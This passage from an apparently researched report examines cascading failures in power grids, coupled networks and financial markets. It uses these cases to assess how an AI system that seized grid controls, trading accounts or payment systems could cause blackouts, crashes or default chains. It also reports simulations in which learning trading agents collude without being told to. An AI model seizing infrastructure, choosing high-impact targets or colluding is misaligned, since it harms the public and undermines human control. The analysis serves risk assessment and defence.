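| Nodes removed at random | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
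|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

There is little warning before the collapse. With 30% of nodes removed, the pair is close to collapsing but only nine percentage points worse off than the single network. Near the threshold, the cascade also slows for a long time before the final collapse. Valdez and colleagues see this as an opportunity because a small effort at that stage could stop the cascade, but the people in charge might just as easily think the trouble is ending.

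A few very well-connected hubs make a coupled pair of networks more vulnerable to random failures, because a hub can have a poorly connected partner in the other network and fails when that partner does. In a single network, such hubs have the opposite effect, making it more resistant to random failures than a network whose nodes are all alike.

### Partial dependence and distance

In practice, some nodes can work without a partner. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, give the example of computer servers with emergency power supplies. If only a share q of the nodes depend on a partner, the last factor in the equation changes from 1 − exp(−kP) to 1 − q·exp(−kP), because an unattached partner now matters only to the nodes that need one. When P is tiny, this factor is close to 1 − q instead of zero. A small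 working part can therefore survive on its independent nodes, which makes a gradual decline possible.

According to Son and colleagues, a system of two similar networks collapses abruptly if more than a third of the nodes depend on a partner, and declines gradually if fewer do. Fully coupled networks need an average of about 2.46 links per node to hold together, compared with 1.5 when a third of the nodes are dependent and 1 for a network on its own. Valdez and colleagues report that making the best-connected nodes independent protects the system much better than choosing nodes at random.

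This model does not include time, but a server with a battery is independent only until the battery runs out, so q would rise hour by hour in a long outage. Two networks that could only have declined gradually on the first evening might be able to collapse suddenly by the next morning, even if nothing else had broken.

Son and colleagues also warn that their results are for randomly wired networks. They expected collapse to be generally less abrupt in real infrastructure, which occupies physical space. Later studies summarised by Valdez and colleagues found that the abruptness depends on the distance between nodes that rely on each other. On a square lattice, where each node links only to its nearest neighbours, the decline is gradual if these interdependent nodes are close together. If they can be more than about eight steps apart, the collapse is abrupt, because damage in one place can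 cause new damage far away. By this reasoning, a water company that relies on a computer in the next building adds less to the risk of abrupt collapse than one that relies on a data centre across the country.

### Random and targeted damage

Worn-out parts fail more or less at random, but attackers can choose what to break. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) measured how much that choice matters, using models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid. Removing ten random nodes from each area left an average of 20% of electricity demand unmet. The average was 72% when the ten nodes carrying the most power were removed, and 5% when the ten carrying the least were removed.

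Damage can also do more harm when it is concentrated in one place. Random failures have to remove a certain share of a coupled system before it collapses, so a larger system can survive more of them. Valdez and colleagues describe spatial networks in which size doesn't give this protection against concentrated damage. If the damage covers a circle above a critical radius, it spreads until the whole system fails, but damage within a smaller circle doesn't spread. The critical radius is the same for systems of any size.

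An AI system's choice of targets could resemble either pattern. If its goal were to cause a blackout and it could identify the substations that carried the most power, the 72% figure would be the better guide. The July agents had a different goal and took over whichever machines helped them reach it. Agents like those would hit a grid's most important nodes only by accident, but their choices wouldn't be entirely random, because well-connected computers are more useful to seize.

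### Testing the models on power grids

Many of these models are *topological*, meaning they use only the map of what connects to what. In a typical one, a failed node's load passes to its neighbours. Electric current instead redistributes over every available path, so the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles from the last, as Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*.

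Hines and colleagues tested how well blackouts can be predicted from a power grid's map by measuring the same simulated failures in two ways. They used the map alone to calculate connectivity loss, the average share of power stations that a node can no longer reach. They then used a model of power flows to calculate the size of the blackout. The two measures followed similar trends when averaged over many simulations, but their correlation was 0.48 for individual failures and 0.21 for random failures. Connectivity loss roughly predicted the minimum size of a blackout, but many failures with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts.

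Using the wrong model can also lead to the wrong precautions. An earlier topological study, which drew attention from government and the press, concluded that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate harm. In the power-flow model, such attacks did the least harm. The power-flow model is also simplified. For example, it uses approximate equations and leaves out human operators making decisions under stress. Its percentages are therefore better for comparing kinds of attack than for predicting a particular blackout.

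The models also differ on whether connecting two systems can make them safer. In the original coupled model, it never does. Brummitt and colleagues found that an intermediate level of connection was safest. They modelled load as grains of sand dropped at random on the nodes of two connected networks. A node with too many grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may topple too. Raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the excess load.

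Beyond the best number of links, the chance of a large cascade rose again, because cascades crossed over from the other network more often and each new link added capacity, which let more load build up and feed larger cascades. The largest cascades across both networks together also grew, so two grid companies that connected to protect themselves could increase the danger to everyone. If the networks differed in size or load, only one could have its preferred number of links. Brummitt and colleagues based their work on two real grids in the southeastern United States, which had 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. But sand in their model moves only to neighbouring nodes, so Hines and colleagues' objection applies here too.

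Korkali and colleagues studied the connection between a grid and the communication network that controls it. They paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a communication network of similar layout and disabled 5% of the nodes at random. Once a minute, a simulated control centre collected readings from every node it could reach and ordered the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve overloaded lines.

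Korkali and colleagues tried three versions of a model linking a power grid to a communication network. In the first, batteries kept the communication network running whatever happened to the grid. In the second, a communication node could fail if its area lost power. In both, the grid withstood damage better when more of its nodes had a communication link, because the control centre could stop overloads from spreading. In the third, a power node failed as soon as its communication node did, and more links made the grid weaker. They call this version extreme because engineers design control systems to avoid such failures. In the topological model they ran for comparison, the grid was most robust with no links.

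Their result is good evidence that connecting systems can reduce ordinary accidents, but weaker evidence about a takeover, because every version assumes that whoever runs the control centre is trying to help. An AI system that held the control centre could use the same links to create overloads, and batteries that kept the communication network running would also keep the AI system in control. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, agree that models of coupled systems need realistic power flows, but they find that coupling can still produce cascades. Their remedy is to redistribute power so that communication nodes keep their supply and no line overloads, which also requires a trustworthy operator.

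### The Italian blackout of 2003

The coupled model is famous largely because of a blackout across Italy on 28 September 2003. In the usual account, given by Son and colleagues, a failure in the grid cut power to the computer network that regulated it, the loss of communication caused more failures in the grid, and the two networks brought each other down.

Havlin and colleagues illustrate this with a map of Italy. One power station fails and four servers lose power. Three more servers then lose their connection to the main network, the stations that depend on them shut down, and eventually more than half of the system has failed. The cascade is a simulation that uses real locations. The modellers assumed that each server depended on the nearest power station and applied their own rules for how failures spread, so the map cannot show that those rules describe what actually happened.

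Danziger and Barabási (2022), in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, dispute the account. They conclude from the sequence of events that overloaded transmission lines caused the blackout, as they have many others, and that the loss of communications prolonged it by hampering repairs. In their 2020 preprint, they say more bluntly that the communication failures "did not trigger a domino-like cascade" in the grid. They add that more than a decade of research has produced no convincing evidence of cascades in the grid setting off cascades in other infrastructures. Telephone network failures rarely cause power cuts, although telephones do fail when the power goes out. Danziger knows the models well, having earlier published some with Shlomo Havlin, one of the original researchers.

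Two of the model's creators, Buldyrev and Havlin, have since accepted in a review with Valdez and colleagues that the model "cannot be directly applied" to a grid and its control system. They describe the original example as only an illustration. For example, a real grid can keep working after it splits into separate islands, and operators sometimes split it on purpose to stop a cascade, but in the model every island except the largest fails. Valdez and colleagues still maintain that control system failures often play a crucial part in real blackouts.

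Both sides now agree that the equation for P doesn't describe the Italian grid, and that lost communications made the blackout worse. They still disagree about whether the loss made the blackout spread or made it last longer. Danziger and Barabási have the stronger case, since the opposing account rests largely on a simulation. If they are right, mutual dependence mainly makes an outage longer.

### Buffers and repair time

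The models above count failures but mostly leave out how long outages last. A failure spreads to a dependent system only if the outage outlasts that system's backup supply. A regional blackout, such as the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025, starts draining thousands of backup batteries and fuel tanks at once.

Suppose an AI system seizes a region's grid controls and cuts the power for six hours, and supply returns as soon as engineers regain control. A telephone exchange with a four-hour battery is down for the last two hours, while a hospital with 24 hours of generator fuel has power throughout. If the engineers instead need another 20 hours after regaining control to restore supply, the outage lasts 26 hours, even though the AI system held control for only six. The exchange is then down for 22 hours, and the hospital is without power for the last two.

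Restarting also takes time. If the exchange needs 10 hours of checks before it can reconnect its customers, even the original six-hour power cut interrupts its service for 12 hours, twice as long as the AI system held control. At each step along a chain of dependencies, the buffer shortens the outage and the restart time lengthens it. Disruption therefore fades along chains with large buffers and quick restarts, and grows along those with small buffers and slow restarts. The same arithmetic applies to production networks, where the buffers are stocks of parts.

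Buffers also need refilling. After a six-hour outage the hospital has fuel for 18 hours, so it would be less prepared for a second seizure the next day.

Repairs can begin while a cascade is still under way. Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues (2016), in *Recovery of Interdependent Networks*, modelled crews who repair failed nodes bordering the part of the network that still works. If each of these nodes had more than a critical chance of being repaired, the cascade stopped and the system recovered fully. La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein (2018), in *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks*, tried reconnecting isolated fragments before they failed. Two coupled networks with about three links per node collapsed after losing 20% of their nodes without intervention, but only after losing 80% if every fragment was reconnected. No real crew would manage to reconnect every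 fragment, particularly with an AI system interfering, but reconnecting even some of them increased the damage the networks could withstand.

Repair depends on other systems. Danziger and Barabási collected records of more than five million US power cuts in 2019. For most electricity companies, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages 95% of the time, but after major storms it fell well short. Crews may have been overstretched, or they may have been unable to reach the damage. A tropical storm that flooded roads around Houston in September 2019 made it possible to test these explanations. More than 30 kilometres from a flooded road, crews fixed over 95% of outages within ten hours, about as fast as in normal weather. Within five kilometres, 40% had still not been fixed after ten hours.

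A general shortage of crews would have slowed repairs everywhere, so the pattern suggests that the roads caused the delays. It isn't conclusive, because the flooding may also have done more damage to equipment near those roads. Evidence from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 supports the same explanation, however. Investigators recorded at least 85 cases in which one system's recovery depended on another, including flooded roads that delayed power repairs and had to be drained with electric pumps.

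In the model Danziger and Barabási built from this, repair speed is the normal speed multiplied by 1 − α(1 − y), where y is the share of the nearby supporting network that is working and α measures how much repair depends on that network. This α is unrelated to Motter and Lai's. If α is 1 and half of the local roads are closed, repairs go at half speed. Two networks that support each other's repairs recover normally from small shocks, but after a large enough shock they can become stuck in what Danziger and Barabási call a "catch 22", in which neither can be repaired until the other is working.

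Repair stops completely only if α is exactly 1 and both networks are entirely down. If α is any smaller, repair continues slowly. A real region can also bring in crews, generators and satellite phones from outside. How long that takes depends on how much of the surrounding area is still working, so the damage may be much quicker to repair if a seizure disables one city than if it also disables the cities around it.

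## Financial markets: the 2010 flash crash and slower spirals of selling

A financial market can recover from a cascade much faster than a power grid can, because it has no power lines to repair. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within 36 minutes. In September 2022, however, UK government bond prices fell for days and started rising again only when the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, began buying bonds. The bond market's fall was harder to stop mainly because of borrowed money.

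### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint reconstruction of the crash that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of it and adds an analysis of every trade in the market where the crash began. That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

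Traders were nervous before the crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) attributes their nervousness to bad economic news from Europe and recalls that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen by more than half since the morning.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order. The sale took about 20 minutes. Earlier in the year the same company had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using methods that took account of price.

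High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they rarely hold anything for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they began selling what they had bought. They also traded heavily with one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold.

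This rapid passing of contracts could speed up the selling program, because the program sold in proportion to trading volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders resold the same contracts to each other until volume reached 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even though no new investor had arrived to buy them.

The fall spread to shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. Arbitrageurs bought the falling futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that holds all the shares in the index. By 2:45:28, the E-mini market had buy orders left for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

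At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. The market reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and the E-mini began to recover. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 afterward.

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had turned. Trading firms had set their software to stop trading when prices moved too far, and much of it stopped at about the same time. Falling prices also triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a share drops to a chosen level. Some of these orders met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over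 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

By 3:08 most prices were close to normal. The exchanges then cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from their pre-crash levels. These trades involved 286 securities, according to SEC testimony soon afterwards. The exchanges did not cancel trades at smaller discounts, such as 50%.

### How much one seller can cause

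Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts among the 15,000 or so that traded the E-mini that week. The sell order was for 75,000 contracts, but these 16 and the slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day without holding much, never held more than 6,000 between them. The high-frequency traders responded to price changes much as they had on the previous three days, although the slower firms did not. The order was far larger than these firms were willing to hold, so prices could collapse without any fast trader malfunctioning or panicking.

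Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the seller's trades and found that half of its orders were limit orders, which specify a worst acceptable price, so the program was not just selling at any price. They argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash. Without arbitrage, buyers of futures have to absorb sales of futures without help from buyers of shares. On this account, an order of the same size would have done less harm on a day when arbitrage kept working.

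A third explanation is spoofing by Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders. US authorities charged him with it in 2015, and he pleaded guilty the next year. According to the CFTC, for part of 6 May he displayed $170 million to $200 million of sell orders, at least a fifth of all those visible in the E-mini market. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), a review by a financial industry body, lists spoofing among the main causes. But Sarao had switched his program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used the same technique on other days without causing a crash. He probably did little more than help to reduce liquidity in the market.

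The three accounts differ on the mechanism, but none describes one trader bringing down a healthy market. The best evidence against that explanation is that the selling program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute during the decline and roughly twice as many a minute during the recovery, when buyers had returned. An AI system with a large trading account could therefore cause a similar crash in a weak market but might fail in a healthy one. It would need a smaller account if it could wait for the market to weaken.

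### Knight Capital

Two years later, a faulty program with the authority to trade nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused an old on-off setting, which still started an abandoned program on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that program began sending orders and did not register that the market had already filled them.

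Knight's trading system made about four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Before trading began, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program there too.

Knight lost more than $460 million. Its trades moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, but the exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of them, and the traders on the other side kept their gains. The market was working normally the same day. Outside investors put $400 million into Knight within a week, and by the end of the year it had agreed to merge with a competitor.

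Knight's case suggests that the owner of a seized trading account would be the main victim. The money it lost would go to other traders. Others would suffer serious losses only if the owner could not pay what it owed, or if the price moves forced someone else to sell.

### Forced selling

Funds often borrow to buy more assets than their own money would cover. Suppose a fund buys assets worth 1,000 with 900 of borrowed money and 100 of its own. The 100 is its equity, and its leverage (assets divided by equity) is ten. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 980. The debt is still 900, so equity drops to 80 and leverage rises above 12. If lenders insist on a maximum of ten, the fund can keep only 800 of assets and must sell 180, nine times the 20 it lost.

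Those sales lower the price again. If selling 180 pushes it down a further 1%, the remaining 800 of assets lose 8 and the fund has to sell another 72. The next round of sales is about 26, and the selling eventually stops with the price down about 3.6% in total.

If the market is thinner, so that selling 180 lowers the price by 3%, the second round of sales is 216, larger than the first. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 13% and the fund's equity from 100 to about 19. The ratio of one round's sales to the previous round's corresponds to r in the branching model. It starts at 0.4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, but it changes from round to round and eventually drops as the fund runs out of assets to sell.

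The first fund's sales can force other funds to sell too. A second fund with 800 of assets and 100 of equity has leverage of 9.3 after the original 2% fall, which is still under the limit. If the first fund's sales then lower the price by another 1%, the second fund's leverage reaches 10.2 and it must sell as well. This can happen because the two funds own the same assets, even if the second has never dealt with the first or heard of it.

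Even if the price later returns to its starting level, the fund in the thin market recovers to only about 49 of its original 100, because it sold most of its assets at low prices before they rose again.

### Unpaid debts

Losses also spread when firms fail to pay each other. In *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001), Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe showed how to work out who pays what when everyone's ability to pay depends on everyone else's. Each firm pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

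pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢpⱼ)

Here pᵢ is what firm i pays, Lᵢ is what it owes in total, eᵢ is what it has apart from money due from the other firms, and aⱼᵢ is the share of firm j's debts owed to firm i. One can solve this by assuming that every firm pays in full, finding the firms that can't, reducing their payments, and checking again. With n firms, this takes at most n rounds.

For example, suppose A owes B 100, B owes C 90, and C owes D 80. A has 110, and, not counting what they are owed, B has 20 and C has 15. Everyone can pay. Then an AI system takes 60 from A.

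| Firm | Owes | Has, before others pay | Pays | Pays if default costs a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 20 | 70 | 48 |
| C | 80 | 15 | 80 | 50.4 |

A and B default, but C has enough left to pay D in full, so the chain stops there. The owners of A, B and C have lost 60 in total, exactly what the AI system took, because defaults in this model pass a loss on without adding to it.

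Real defaults do add to the total loss, through legal costs and hurried sales. The last column shows what happens if each failed firm loses a fifth of its assets before paying anyone. C now fails too, D is nearly 30 short, and the original loss of 60 grows to about 95.

An AI system could also start the chain without stealing anything, by locking A's payment system on the day the money was due. B would still miss its payment to C. But A would still have its 110, so a short loan from a central bank could cover B's and C's payments until A's system worked again. After a theft, a loan would only delay the shortfall, because the stolen money would still be missing.

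### The gilt crisis of 2022

On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and investors sold UK government bonds, known as gilts. Within days the yield on 30-year gilts, which rises as their price falls, rose by about 1.6 percentage points, and the price of a typical long gilt fell by roughly a quarter.

Many pension schemes had invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy gilts so that the funds' value moves in line with the pensions the schemes must pay. It was not unusual for a fund to hold £300 of gilts for every £100 of equity. If gilt prices fell by a quarter, those amounts would become £225 and £25, and the fund's leverage (the ratio of gilts to equity) would rise from three to nine. To return to three, the fund would have to sell £150 of gilts, two-thirds of what remained.

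The alternative was to ask the pension schemes for more money. Most had it, and higher yields had improved their long-term finances by reducing the estimated cost of future pensions. But some LDI funds served many small schemes whose trustees met rarely and took days or weeks to move cash, while lenders wanted it within a day or so.

Fund managers warned the Bank of England on 27 September that some funds were about to collapse. The Bank estimated that a collapse could put at least £50 billion of long gilts on a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. The next morning the Bank offered to buy long gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days and had sold them all by January.

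Forced selling caused only part of the fall. Investors also disliked the government's tax plans, most of which it soon abandoned. Bank staff later attributed at least half of the drop in gilt prices to sales by LDI funds, which would mean that leverage roughly doubled the effect of the original news.

### Price errors and lasting losses

The price falls of May 2010 reversed quickly because few of the sellers needed the money. The mutual fund company was hedging, the fast traders were reducing positions they had held for seconds, and investors with cash could see that Accenture shares were worth more than the one cent they had fallen to. Once buyers returned, nothing in the market prevented prices from recovering. In September 2022, the lower price itself gave the funds a reason to sell, and pausing trading for five seconds or a whole afternoon would not have changed what they owed.

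An episode in 2013 was closer to a takeover than the flash crash or the slower spirals were. On 23 April, hackers used one password to take over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within minutes. It regained it almost as quickly when the agency denied the report, because the truth was easy to check.

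An AI system that spread false news or placed absurd orders would probably produce this reversible kind of crash. The crash could still do lasting harm if it pushed leveraged funds past their limits before anyone corrected the error. A fund that has a day to find more cash can survive a fall that lasts 20 minutes, but a fund whose lender sells its holdings automatically may not. Regulators can also limit the damage, as they did after 2022 when they told LDI funds to hold a buffer large enough to withstand a 2.5 percentage point rise in yields.

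Some of these conditions exist today. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) finds that hedge funds are still highly leveraged by historical standards and make similar trades in several countries' bonds. Their selling appears to have contributed to a recent rise in French yields, although the rise had little effect on other markets and gilts traded normally.

### AI trading agents

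According to the same report, recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The report connects financial stability to this problem of control, and it treats cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat than before.

Finance companies have begun giving AI agents authority to act, mostly within limits. The main source on this is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered in full use agents to support human decisions. Some 46% have agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% have agents with broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the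 whole financial system, considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited.

The committee worries more about many agents following their rules at once than about one agent breaking them. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned central banks in her June speech *Agents of change* to expect more technological surprises. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that agents could make a crisis more volatile if they respond in the same way to the same triggers. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything they do.

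Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the committee, has worried about this for longer. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), he considered trading models that amplify shocks, and models that learn to profit from instability or to collude. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His warnings are about what could happen, and they are compatible with the view that little has happened yet.

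Experiments give mixed support to the fear of herding, in which traders copy others and ignore their own information. Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, in a 2025 Federal Reserve paper subtitled *Taming the Animal Spirits*, gave language models a test that earlier researchers had used on finance professionals. Traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing with an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price already reflects the earlier trades, so the rational choice in the basic version is to follow one's own hint. The models did so 61% to 97% of the time, and the professionals 46% to 51%. In some variations, however, instructing the models to maximise profit led them to herd when herding was profitable.

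That result is reassuring about imitation but provides little evidence about Breeden's worry, because the experiment gave each trader a separate hint. Agents built on the same model and reading the same headline would effectively share one hint, so they could all sell at once without copying anybody. Rational agents would be just as prone to this common-mode failure as foolish ones.

The evidence on collusion is more troubling. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which a few well-informed traders used reinforcement learning, adjusting their strategies by trial and error to increase their profits. The traders could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, and they sustained higher profits at other traders' expense. Sometimes they did so by learning to punish a rival that traded more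 aggressively. In other conditions they all became overcautious after chance losses had steered them away from bolder strategies. The second route requires no sophistication, so it is harder for a regulator to detect by looking for intent. The simulation used simple learning programs, not language models, and this kind of collusion makes markets less efficient without necessarily making them crash.

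The Bank is running its own simulations to look for features of an agent's design that encourage herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that it is also working with other countries' authorities. One joint effort is Project Logos, in which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and its partners put language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. Such a simulation could give every agent the same model and the same news, the case that the Federal Reserve experiment left out.

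### Trading halts and kill switches

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically after a large price move. The United States had a market-wide one in 2010, but after 2:30 p.m. only a 20% fall would have triggered it. Under the tighter rule regulators have since adopted, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again when it falls 13%, but neither fall stops trading after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. The index was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so today's rule would have halted the market that afternoon. A separate rule pauses trading in individual shares that move too far too quickly.

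The five-second pause in 2010 is the most famous evidence that halts work. Prices began to recover as soon as it ended, even though the big seller was still selling, but a single case can't show whether buyers would have come back anyway. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule halted US trading on four days. The market reopened in an orderly way each time, and an industry review found that the halts had worked as intended, but prices fell further on some of those days. A halt gives people time to find out whether a price is wrong, so it can't help much when prices are falling for good reason.

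Trading halts can also cause selling. Traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes the price toward the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market hit the first threshold within about 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, it hit the second in about two minutes. The authorities suspended the scheme that night, after four trading days. The two thresholds were unusually close together, so once the market hit the first, traders could see that the second was near. The US thresholds are further apart, and the 2020 review found little sign of a magnet effect.

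Stopping one market can also disrupt others. On 24 August 2015, the rule for individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Because some of the underlying shares were halted or not yet open, arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Menkveld and Yueshen think arbitrage also failed in 2010, but in 2015 the safeguards contributed to the failure.

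A kill switch is narrower in that it can stop a particular trader or program and leave the market open. It would have saved Knight most of its money. Breeden has suggested that the Bank's research could explore whether markets need a larger version, with guardrails that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, as Berchem reports in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*.

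For a single seized account, an off switch at the broker or exchange is a good remedy, provided the AI system does not control the switch and somebody notices in time. Switching off every AI agent at once is riskier, because some would be buying and others would be halfway through a pair of trades meant to offset each other's risk. In 2010, many firms' software stopped trading for sensible reasons, and the prices of individual shares collapsed because so few buyers remained. The more of a market's everyday buying AI agents do, the more a general switch-off would resemble the 2010 crash.

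Neither remedy deals with debt. Gilts trade mostly between dealers and their customers, so no single exchange could stop the market. If the authorities had found a way to halt gilt trading in September 2022, the LDI funds would still have owed their lenders cash and would have lost their quickest way of raising it.

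## Electricity: regional blackouts and the services that depend on power

Operators cannot pause a power grid while they work out what has gone wrong, as an exchange can pause a falling market, because power stations have to generate electricity at the moment customers use it. A grid can collapse in seconds or minutes, and restarting it usually takes hours or days. An AI system that set off a collapse might therefore leave millions of people without power overnight, even if it lost control almost immediately.

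### How a grid fails

In a conventional power station, steam, gas or water spins a heavy rotor to generate alternating current. All the rotors on one grid turn in step, which gives the grid a single frequency of 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If customers use more power than the stations supply, the difference is drawn from the energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid. If the stations supply too much, the frequency rises.

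The wrong frequency can damage a generator, too much current can overheat a line, and too high a voltage can ruin insulation. Protective devices measure these quantities and automatically disconnect, or *trip*, a generator, line or transformer when a reading passes a set limit. This protects the equipment but leaves the rest of the grid to make up for the loss. When a line trips, its current flows along other lines, which may then overload, and when a power station trips, the others have to replace its output.

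Grid operators can break this sequence by cutting off some of their customers, which they call *load shedding*. If a grid is 2,000 megawatts (MW) short, disconnecting 2,000 MW of demand restores the balance, and everyone else keeps their power. Operators can order load shedding, and automatic equipment does it when the frequency falls too far.

### Overloaded lines: North America, 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began as a local problem in Ohio. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in the control room of the electricity company FirstEnergy stopped working, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped, although each was carrying less than its rated maximum. Their current moved to smaller lines, which overloaded and tripped. People outside the control room phoned to report trouble, but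 the operators had no alarms to confirm it and were slow to act.

Just before 4:06 another major line overloaded and tripped. Over the next seven minutes or so, the cascade spread through eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), the affected area had about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days. Parts of Ontario had more than a week of rolling blackouts, in which operators cut power to one area after another. One reason was that several of the province's nuclear reactors had shut down and needed days to restart.

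The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force sorted the causes of the August 14, 2003 blackout into four groups. The companies involved did not understand their system well enough, the operators did not know what state it was in that afternoon, FirstEnergy had not properly trimmed the trees along its power lines, and the regional coordinators who should have helped lacked the means to diagnose the problem.

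The task force also judged that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last major line tripped could have prevented the blackout. The region went on to lose about 40 times as much. The operators had time to make the cut but didn't know it was needed. Operators who had just taken a control room back from an AI system could be in a similar position, because they could not be sure which readings to believe.

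### Rising voltage: Iberia, 2025

The power grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, too fast for anyone to stop it. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the event the first blackout on the European grid caused by excessive voltage.

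*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the mechanism for non-specialists. Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth through a grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one can produce it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators need equipment that can absorb it close to where the voltage is rising.

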